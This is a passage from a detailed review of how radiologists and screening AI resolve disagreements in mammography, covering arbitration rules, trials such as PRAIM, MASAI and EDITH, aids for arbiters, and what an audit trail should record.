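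The 13 correct AI findings that second readers dismissed fit the same pattern. Across the whole experiment, second readers cleared 193 false alarms and found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed. They also added 55 false alarms and dropped 13 cancers, all of which the AI had flagged. A radiologist who is readier to reject the AI's boxes will reject more false ones, but some true ones as well. (These totals are approximate, because the published counts imply more false alarms from human first readers than their reported specificity allows.)

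The results support telling clinicians when an opinion comes from an AI and what that AI tends to get wrong. They do not show whether second readers should see the first reader's opinion before forming their own, because every second reader worked with the first reader's marks.

### Separate roles instead of joint reading

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that clinicians and AI should mostly stop judging the same images together. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they wrote that combining their work leads to automation bias and "automation neglect", in which radiologists discount correct AI findings. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company.

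Their main evidence is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 227 radiologists underweighted an AI's information about chest X-rays. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure.

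RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* sets out three ways to divide the work:

- The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

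Rajpurkar and Topol prefer the last of these, case allocation, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. The AI could rule out normal cases, or its risk score could determine how many people read each case. The Swedish MASAI trial used risk scores this way, though a radiologist still read every examination. Rajpurkar has also proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about, while clinicians read the others and see its output only when they are unsure.

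Case allocation would prevent many of the errors that arise when clinicians and AI influence each other, but only by removing the second opinion. If the AI clears a scan alone, no clinician can disagree, and a confident mistake goes unnoticed until the patient becomes ill. Dividing the work by task has a similar weakness. An AI that only drafts a report from the radiologist's interpretation will not catch a missed tumour, and one that summarises the record can bias the radiologist by leaving something out.

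*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or triage tool. It advises against ruling out serious disease on an AI's all-clear alone, because when disease is rare, most all-clears are correct even if the AI misses subtle abnormalities. Its evidence is limited, since 18 of its 21 studies were retrospective and none measured patient outcomes.

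Joint reading may also improve with better design and experience. The AI in the Everett trial improved physicians' scores on the same cases where an ordinary chatbot had not. In the American study of blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rejected far fewer AI flags by the second year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that they accepted the AI's negative results 13 percentage points more often than its positive ones. A one-off experiment in which radiologists neglect an unfamiliar AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat it after a year or two of routine use.

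Patients may object as well. All the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, preferred humans to AI and wanted human oversight, although they saw value in combining the two. Some worried that radiologists would lose skill if they discussed only the images an AI had selected.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy and later outcomes before services adopt any of these models. If a pilot lets an AI clear cases alone, radiologists should read a random sample of the cleared cases without knowing the AI's result. Otherwise there would be no disagreements to examine among the cases that only the AI has read.

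## Which disagreements should go to another reader?

Most disagreements between a radiologist and a screening AI concern healthy women, so a service that sends every disagreement to an arbiter uses most of the arbiter's time on false alarms. The evidence favours sending only the most suspicious cases. In a large German study that limited alerts to the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, about one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Programmes that reviewed a wider range of AI flags needed 100 or more reviews to find each cancer.

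### Three rules compared

Suppose two readers assess the same 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer. Each reader has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. The service could recall a woman if either reader flags her, or only if both do. It could also recall the women whom both flag and send the cases on which the readers disagree to an arbiter. Suppose that, of those cases, the arbiter recalls 60% of the women with cancer and dismisses 90% of the false alarms.

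| Rule | Cancers found | False recalls | PPV | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 595 | 4,965 | 11% | 0 |
| Recall if either flags | 684 | 9,682 | 7% | 0 |
| Recall only if both flag | 506 | 248 | 67% | 0 |
| Arbitrate discordant cases | 613 | 1,191 | 34% | 9,612 |

These figures assume that further tests find every cancer among the women recalled. The arbiter's 60% and 90% are illustrative.

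Arbitration finds 107 more cancers than recalling only when both readers flag a case, but it adds 943 false recalls, or about nine per extra cancer. Recalling when either reader flags a case would find another 71 cancers, but with about 119 more false recalls for each. Few services would accept that many false recalls, so they employ arbiters.

The choice of rule matters less if the readers make the same mistakes. If both miss the same 10% of cancers, the either-flag rule finds 630 cancers, the two-flag rule 560 and arbitration 602.

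The arbiter's skill matters more. An arbiter who recalled 25% of the discordant women, whether or not they had cancer, would find 550 cancers and cause 2,607 false recalls, which is no better than recalling a quarter of them at random. The AIMS panels were about as poor at telling which flags were for interval and next-round cancers.

### Alerts after a radiologist has cleared the scan

A cheaper option is to ask the same radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Vara, which employs some of the authors, supplied the software.

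Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious scans, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. If either radiologist considered a scan suspicious, it went to a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the patient.

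For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the viewer. The AI rated 3,959 of their scans highly suspicious, and the software showed an alert for the 2,233 that a radiologist had cleared. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts. They called back 541 of the women concerned, and 204 of those called back had cancer. That is 38%, compared with about 15% of the women called back in the group read without AI.

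Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because an alert followed one radiologist's all-clear, and the other radiologist may already have flagged the scan. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and would not always have caused harm. It made up 30% of the safety-net cancers, compared with 17% of the cancers in the group without AI.

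Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. In each case, the radiologist who had judged the scan clear also rejected the alert, just as pathologists usually decide on challenges to their own diagnoses in second reads. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check these women's outcomes after two to three years. The AI also scored the scans that were read without it, and 3,140 of those would have qualified for the safety net. Following the women in this second group could show how many cancers emerge when nobody sees an alert.

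### When the AI sees nothing

Disagreements in the other direction were far less productive. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to consensus, which led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses. These scans accounted for a quarter of the AI group's consensus conferences and about 1% of its cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the scans the AI tagged as normal. Human reading would fall by 56.7%. Compared with reading without AI, recalls would be 15.0% lower and cancer detection would be 16.7% higher. In the study itself, detection was 17.6% higher.

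The 20 cancers may understate what radiologists can find in such scans. In the group without AI, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. The tag may have falsely reassured some radiologists, as the absence of a mark seems to have done in the Nottingham experiment. But radiologists sent about 5% of these scans to consensus in both groups, so they were not obviously less vigilant with AI. Chance could also just about explain the gap.

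PRAIM was also not randomised. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had marked the images in the same program. The main result, 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for this habit. The adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

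### An extra reader after two have cleared the scan

The arrangement used in GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, was used earlier in Hungary. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes its introduction at four screening sites with the same product, Mia. As in Aberdeen, an additional arbitrator reviewed the scans that were cleared in double reading but flagged by Mia. Several authors were employees of Mia's maker.

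In an extended pilot in 2021, three arbitrators reviewed every flagged scan and one of them made the final decision. They recalled 22 of 1,024 women, of whom 13 had cancer. Women had already received the result of the ordinary double reading, so the service had to call back some who had just been given the all-clear. From July 2022, the sites used the system routinely and gave women a result only after the extra review. They also chose a stricter operating point to save work, and a single arbitrator decided each case. Of 1,186 women flagged by January 2023, the arbitrators recalled 48, of whom 11 had cancer.

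An even stricter operating point would have cut the 1,186 reviews to 457 and kept 10 of the 11 cancers. Arbitrators had reviewed all 457 cases, so this calculation doesn't rely on guessing what they would have done.

The table compares the yield of extra reviews in the three programmes.

| Disagreement reviewed | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: AI highly suspicious, radiologist clears | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |
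| Hungary, stricter setting: AI flags, double reading clears | 457 | 24 | 10 | 46 |
| Hungary, routine use: AI flags, double reading clears | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| GEMINI: AI flags, double reading clears | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| PRAIM: AI normal, radiologist flags | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 402 |

PRAIM's alerts did so well partly because the AI flagged only the most suspicious scans. The alerts also came after one reader had cleared the scan instead of two, when more cancers were left to find. The Hungarian follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so it cannot show how many cancers the arbitrators dismissed.

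### Deciding in advance how many people read a scan

The Swedish MASAI trial used the AI's score to assign one or two radiologists to each scan before any disagreement could arise. Only scans with the top score of 10 got two. Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and produced no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

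The trial's interim results showed a 44% reduction in readings, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. That works out at 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so a second radiologist read the scans of roughly one woman in eight. The risk is that if the only radiologist misses a cancer on a scan with a low score, there is no disagreement to prompt another look.

Another approach is to send radiologists only the scans the AI is uncertain about. Eisemann and colleagues cite a retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues in which the AI decided the cases it could confidently classify as normal or highly suspicious, and radiologists read the rest. The combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. A more cautious service could have one radiologist read every scan and add a second only for the uncertain ones.

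MASAI gives the most human attention to the highest scores, while uncertainty-based routing gives it to scores in the middle. Uncertainty-based routing makes sense if the AI is nearly always right at both extremes. It fails when the AI is confident but wrong, as with the 45 cancers that PRAIM's radiologists found in scans tagged as normal. That was only 1.7 cancers per 10,000 such scans, but nobody would have read those scans under full automation.

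A disagreement can also go to a second human reader instead of straight to an arbiter. Ng and colleagues cite a simulation in which the AI served as second reader only when it agreed with the first human, and a second human read the scan otherwise. The share of cases needing arbitration fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, and up to 87% fewer cases needed a second human reading. When the same AI acted as an independent second reader in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the arbitration share rose to 12.3%.

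This arrangement saves work but probably detects few additional cancers. When only the AI flags a woman, the second human reader can clear her without anyone else looking. The arrangement is better suited to a service that wants to keep its current results with fewer staff than to one that hopes to find cancers its readers miss.

### What simulated arbitration can show

Much of the research on these rules uses old mammograms. When the AI flags a scan that both original readers cleared, no arbiter reviewed it, so researchers have to assume what an arbiter would have decided.

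*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* shows how much can depend on that assumption. It compares 11 ways of combining AI and radiologists, using 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018 that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for two of them, converted to rates per 100,000 women. The last column is based on the assumption that consensus would have caught every interval cancer sent to it.

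| Who reads | Recalls | Cancers found | Cancers found, with interval cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read all scans | 3,200 | 610 | |
| Two radiologists read scores 6–10, nobody reads the rest | 2,600 | 600 | 630 |
| Two radiologists read score 10, nobody reads the rest | 1,200 | 530 | 560 |

Leaving exams with scores of 1 to 5 unread would halve the reading. Depending on what the arbiters did, this method would find either 10 fewer cancers than double reading or 20 more. If they upheld the flags on a quarter of the interval cancers, as the AIMS panels did, it would find about 608 cancers, practically the same number as double reading.

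A simulation can show how many cases would need arbitration, the limits on how many cancers a rule could find, and how good the arbiters would have to be. In the opening example, arbitration finds more cancers than a single reader only if the arbiter recalls more than half of the discordant women who have cancer. But a simulation cannot show whether real arbiters would do that well, or whether the first reader would be less careful knowing that an AI was checking the scan.

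It also relies on incomplete records because, as Eisemann and colleagues point out, women whom only the AI flagged had no further tests.

Retrospective triage results need the same caution. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations in which only scans the AI rated high-risk went on to a radiologist. This approach could reduce human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The 2.7% figure does not account for any change in how radiologists would read once most of the easy normal scans were removed.

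### Bypassing the arbiter at very high scores

If arbiters cannot see the faint signs that an AI responds to, a service could act on a very high score without asking them. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a retrospective Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2020) that tested such a scheme on 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. Women with very high scores whom two radiologists had cleared would get a more thorough examination, such as an MRI scan. The AI's scores picked out a substantial share of the cancers later found between screenings or at the next round.

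An MRI scan can show a tumour that a mammogram does not, so it adds new evidence, whereas an arbiter only gives another opinion on the same image. In pathology, extra stains also add evidence. But the service has to pay for the MRI scans, and many healthy women would be scanned.

If every alert in PRAIM had led to a recall, up to 1,692 more women would have been called back, or about 6.5 per 1,000 screened. About 250 of them would need to have cancer for these recalls to find cancer as often as recalls without AI. That is more than the number of cancers found among the women who were recalled after a safety-net alert. At PRAIM's operating point, automatic recall would probably be hard to justify on mammography alone. It might work at a much higher threshold, or for a test that few women find burdensome.

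### The cost in readers' time

Replacing the human second reader with AI saves much human reading, even when arbitrations more than double. At the rates from the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, two human readers would do 200,000 readings and 3,900 arbitrations for every 100,000 women. One human and an AI would need 100,000 human readings and 9,400 arbitrations. If readers arbitrate in pairs, each arbitration would have to take about nine times as long as an ordinary reading to cancel the saving.

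Adding the AI to two human readers can only increase the work. Ng and colleagues put the increase at 4% to 6% of all reading. The extra work also falls on the people a service can least spare. In Hungary, the additional arbitrators read an average of 25,000 screens a year, about twice as many as their colleagues.

PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on a safety-net examination, 16 seconds on one tagged as normal, and 30 seconds on one with no label. At 99 seconds each, the 2,233 alerts would have taken about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each cancer found. The true total was probably higher, because a median gives little weight to the slowest cases and the consensus conferences added time.

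One early cost model produced a similar ranking. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compared double reading, AI with radiologist arbitration, and AI alone, and favoured keeping radiologists involved. AI alone could potentially detect more cancers, but it brought higher costs and more follow-up work.

### EDITH, the British trial

The UK has begun a trial large enough to compare two of these arrangements with ordinary double reading. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three groups:

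- Two human experts read the scan, as now.
- One human expert reads the scan and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI first rates the likelihood of cancer as low or high. One human expert reads the low-likelihood scans and two read the others, and they can see the AI's decision.

The trial randomises clinic days, so all women attending a centre on the same day are in the same group. Each centre runs all three arrangements with one AI product, which the researchers assign at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would test five products.

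If the readers disagree about recall, a third expert or a panel decides. In the triage group, a scan with a very high AI score always goes to arbitration, even if the human readers have cleared it. A single radiologist therefore cannot dismiss a strong AI warning, whereas in PRAIM one could. But a scan rated low-likelihood also goes to arbitration if a single reader flags it, and in PRAIM, consensus discussions of that kind of disagreement found only about one cancer per 400 discussions.

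The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That presumably refers to recalls, because when one expert and the AI both clear a scan, only one person has looked at it.

EDITH will compare each AI group with ordinary double reading. The researchers would consider one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Earlier studies suggest that meeting both standards will be difficult. For every 1,000 women, GEMINI's extra reviews found one more cancer but added five recalls. In AIMS, replacing the second reader slightly reduced recalls but found only nine more cancers among 45,602 women after panel review, or 0.2 per 1,000. If EDITH's second-reader group does no better, the trial may still show that AI can save work without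 adding recalls, but not that AI finds more cancer.

The ISRCTN entry also lists arbitration rates, interval cancers and readers' behaviour among the outcomes. Two humans read any mammograms the AI cannot process, but the trial still counts those women in their assigned group, so the results will reflect how the arrangements work for a whole screening population. The design can't easily separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing readers the AI's decision, because the triage group gets both.

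Cambridge University announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, according to Zhang's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The registry had listed 1 May 2026 as the date of first enrolment. On 4 December, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) also reported that recruitment had begun. The £10 million programme will run over the next three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

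The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* presents the EDITH trial as a way to screen with one specialist per mammogram instead of two, which could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for different work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

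Enrolment is due to end in November 2028. The main analysis will come before researchers have counted interval cancers, which they will do once every woman has had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. On the current timetable, the full count of cancers missed under each arrangement is unlikely before late 2031.

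## What helps the person settling a disagreement to decide well?

An arbiter's main difficulty is telling an AI's few correct flags from its many false ones. Marks showing where on the image the AI flagged a problem have some of the better support among the aids researchers have tested. A reminder to check the case when physician and AI disagree did well in one small experiment. Written explanations are riskier because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinicians weighing an AI's answer against their own, so it may not fully apply to an arbiter choosing between a colleague and an AI.

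### A reminder at the moment of disagreement

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians who is responsible for a diagnosis affects how well they use AI. They analysed the answers of 96 hospital physicians in China to ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the country's medical licensing examination. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and then saw one from GPT-5.2, with its reasoning. Physicians could revise their diagnosis only if it differed from the AI's.

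The physicians were in four randomly assigned groups of 24:

| Group | What physicians were told | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | At each disagreement: verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | 71.7% | 0.04 |
| Full responsibility | The clinician alone is responsible, whether or not AI is involved | 59.6% | 0.19 |
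| Equal responsibility | The clinician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |

The second column follows the trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, which paraphrases the prompts. The last column uses a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

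The reminder group's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made practically no difference. Physicians given equal responsibility with the AI were less accurate, which could be due to chance, but their confidence also matched their accuracy much less well. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility with an AI may check less carefully, though they did not measure this.

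The improvement could have come from the reminder, from seeing the AI's confidence level, or from both. Liu and Wu describe the responsibility arrangement as the only difference between the groups, but according to the protocol, the reminder group also saw the confidence level.

How the physicians improved is also unclear. The reminder and equal-responsibility groups both changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet the reminder group was more accurate than the controls and the equal-responsibility group apparently less. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was nearly always right, as is likely on examination questions, the reminder worked mainly by getting physicians to accept good advice, and the poor result with equal responsibility is hard to explain. If GPT-5.2 was often wrong, the reminder may have helped physicians reject bad advice. A service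 would want to know which, because a prompt that only makes people agree with the AI more often would do harm wherever the AI is usually wrong.

The setting was very different from a hospital. According to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the whole session took about ten minutes, including the final questionnaire, which left less than a minute per case. A reminder to verify something might affect people rushing through an online task more than an arbiter who is already looking closely.

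Liu and Wu submitted the trial to the registry in April 2026, almost three months after it ended. They had filed a plan on another platform. They report filing it before collecting data, but according to the protocol, it was filed before the formal analysis. According to the registry, the first participant enrolled on 1 December 2025, nearly four weeks before ethics approval. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to treat the main results with care. The experiment had only 24 physicians per group, so it needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

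The reminder could also lose its effect with repetition, as Liu and Wu acknowledge. The physicians in their study saw it at most ten times. At the disagreement rate in GEMINI, a radiologist would see it on about one mammogram in eight, and an arbiter would see it on nearly every case, since arbiters see little but disagreements. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed radiologists who use an AI for brain bleeds and concluded that such tools need to be specific and fit the workflow. A reminder shown only for the AI's strongest flags would come closer to meeting those needs.

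### Marks on the image

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested whether marks on a scan help clinicians use an AI's advice. *The Lancet Digital Health* later published the study. The 125 participants, from ten countries, looked for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans from 50 patients. Each participant reviewed every case three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were less specialised physicians and trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

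Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, and they tended to ignore correct advice when they were unsure. The annotations made them ignore it less often. The annotations also improved their performance and confidence, especially on the more difficult scans with bleeding.

Yesil reports that when the AI was right and its advice was annotated, the odds of a correct answer were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A reader who gets 80% of scans right alone would then get about 88% right. This ratio combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and excludes scans on which the AI was wrong. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time, perhaps because readers had to check them.

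The finding that ignoring good advice did more damage than following bad advice depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, readers had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. A reader who went against 10% of the correct predictions and followed 30% of the wrong ones would make four errors by ignoring good advice and three by following bad advice, despite being three times as likely to err when the AI was wrong. The count also includes mistakes that had little to do with the AI, because Yesil defines under-reliance as a final decision that conflicts with correct advice. On a yes-or-no question, that covers every error a reader makes when the AI is right.

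*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. They answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice.

Neither result means a screening arbiter should accept more AI flags. The AI in the brain-scan study was right four times out of five, but in ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI only about 1% of the women flagged by AI alone turned out to have cancer. An arbiter who accepted more of these flags would therefore mostly recall healthy women.

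The benefit of showing where to look may carry over, but a location helps only if the arbiter can recognise what is there. The AIMS panels had boxes on their images and still dismissed some cancers that the AI had marked accurately. Researchers also need to test marks that are wrong. An earlier X-ray experiment on annotated advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, so it could not show whether a misplaced mark misleads people.

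### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared kinds of explanation both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In the study, 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI that explained its findings in text, with a heatmap of the relevant part of the image, or with both. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding the heatmap reduced it. A plausible reason is that readers can check the heatmap against the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the heatmap covers the shoulder, the reader has reason to doubt the AI.

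A study in *Nature Medicine* from August 2026, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, tested how a language model's explanations affected primary care physicians and people with no medical training as they diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, untrained people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the AI was right, the explanations helped them more than the answer alone. The explanations therefore made them follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and didn't help them tell which it was. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

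The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% with an explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. With the explanations, though, their confidence better reflected whether they were right. That could help in a dispute, because physicians who recognize when they may be wrong can ask someone else.

Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Arbiters are usually senior, which gives them some protection, but medical training did not always prevent the problem. In the CORA study, Chanda and colleagues found that dermatology physicians gave up correct answers far more often when the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer.

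HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. An arbiter could avoid this by looking at the images before reading the AI's or a colleague's reasoning. The article also reports that the AI did better than people on subtle disease, while people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. If that holds for other products, an arbiter would have more reason to listen to an AI about a faint lesion than about an image with something odd in it.

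Averages can hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second drop could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. A service that introduces explanations should therefore check each arbiter's results as well as the average.

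### Showing how far to trust the AI

Another kind of aid shows the clinician how reliable the AI is on the case in question. Researchers presented one for mammography at the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes its three zones: one where the AI's positive result is reliable, one where its negative result is reliable, and one where the AI is uncertain and radiologists should rely on their own judgement.

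Average sensitivity was 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The researchers apparently tested the display with readers, not only on stored cases, since they compared it with unassisted reading and one of them, Manisha Bahl, called for "larger reader studies". Hall does not give the number of readers or mammograms.

Cancer was clearly much more common among these cases than in ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared were free of cancer. In ordinary screening, that share would be above 99%, even with the same low sensitivity. Probably around half of the cases were cancers, and readers behave differently when cancer is that common.

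Some of the gain may also have come from readers flagging more cases. Specificity did not change significantly, but a small study can easily miss a drop. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancer from healthy cases across all thresholds, also did not change significantly. It should have risen if readers had become much better at recognising cancer. The result is promising but does not yet show that the zones would help an arbiter.

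The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists gives some independent support to the idea behind the uncertain zone, because the AI's output made the radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. However, the display cannot help when the AI is wrong and the software puts the case in a reliable zone.

After the AIMS study, Warren and colleagues made a related proposal to show arbiters a confidence value and the type of lesion for each mark. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this on lung CT scans. Twenty Dutch radiologists each assessed seven scans, first alone and then with an AI that marked nodules and gave its confidence in each. Half of them also saw a description of every nodule, including its size, solidity, edges and location.

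The descriptions made no significant difference to how often radiologists changed their assessments. Trust in the AI fell among those who saw them, perhaps because the descriptions did not always seem to justify the AI's estimate of cancer risk. The descriptions could not reveal how the AI reached its answer, because two radiologists had written them by hand. Everyone saw the confidence values, so the experiment could not test whether those helped. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the descriptions.

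A confidence value is most useful to an arbiter if it is based on disputed cases. A score of 90 out of 100 does not mean a 90% chance of cancer, and the chance is lower still once a radiologist has cleared the woman. A service could instead show how often past flags of the same strength, raised against a radiologist's all-clear, led to a cancer diagnosis. In routine use in Hungary, arbiters found 10 cancers among Mia's 457 strongest flags and only one among the other 729, so an arbiter would have good reason to treat strong and weak flags differently.

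### Earlier images, feedback and written reasons

Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones is already routine in arbitration, and in AIMS it often changed the panels' decisions, sometimes for the worse. But every panel could use any available earlier images, so the study cannot show whether the images improved decisions overall. A fair test would have panels decide the same cases with and without the earlier images, then count how many decisions improved and how many got worse.

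Feedback on outcomes could teach arbiters which of the AI's flags to take seriously, but in screening it is scarce and slow. At the rate seen in AIMS, an arbiter who dismissed 100 flags would see only three or four later cancers, and might wait three years for them. The feedback would also have to show where the cancer appeared, because an arbiter told only that the woman had cancer might wrongly conclude that the AI had located it, even if the AI had marked only other places.

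Practice cases with known answers give immediate feedback. The AIMS readers had such practice and still dismissed most of the AI's correct flags for interval and next-round cancers, though there was no untrained group to compare them with. Ewals and colleagues compared two tutorials on an AI's strengths and common mistakes, one of which also included a quiz with feedback. Both improved radiologists' understanding of the AI, but the quiz made no significant difference to how often they changed their assessments. Practice might help more if it used disputed cases, with a mix of correct and false flags like the one arbiters face.

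A service could also require arbiters to write down why they are overruling the AI. This might catch careless dismissals, and the arbiter could check a reason such as "unchanged since the last mammogram" before signing. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of such a rule. The closest is the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians had to revise or confirm each answer after reading the AI's critique. Most of their changes to actionable decisions were improvements, but the trial had no group that was free to skip the revise-or-confirm step.

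If arbiters had to give a reason only when they overruled the AI, agreeing with it would be easier. That could increase unnecessary recalls where most disputed flags are false, so arbiters should have to give a reason whichever side they take. The extra work would be modest but noticeable. In GEMINI, writing for 30 seconds about each dismissed flag would have added almost 11 hours of senior readers' time for about 10,900 women screened. Choosing from a short list of reasons would be quicker, but arbiters could do it without thinking.

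## What should be recorded, and how is the record used?

A patient's final report gives the decision but may not show that anyone disagreed. To judge whether a service settles disagreements well, a reviewer has to reconstruct them after biopsies or follow-up have shown who was right. This requires an audit trail, which records the AI's output, the clinicians' decisions and the clinicians' reasons, with time stamps to show the order of events.

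### What to write down

The table lists the fields a reviewer would need, filled in for an invented screening case.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Software versions | Breast AI 3.1; mammography system's image software 7.2 |
| Operating point | Flags scores of 0.60 or more |
| AI output | Score 0.71, flagged; 12 February 2024, 10:02 |
| Marked location | One box, left breast, upper outer part |
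| Clinician's first opinion | Reader A: both breasts clear; 14:10, AI output still hidden |
| Clinician's opinion after seeing the AI's | Reader A: still clear; output shown 14:11, answer confirmed 14:12 |
| Who settled it | Readers B and C, 15 February 2024 |
| What they looked at | 2021 and 2024 mammograms, AI box, Reader A's notes |
| Decision and reason | No recall; "density unchanged since 2021" |
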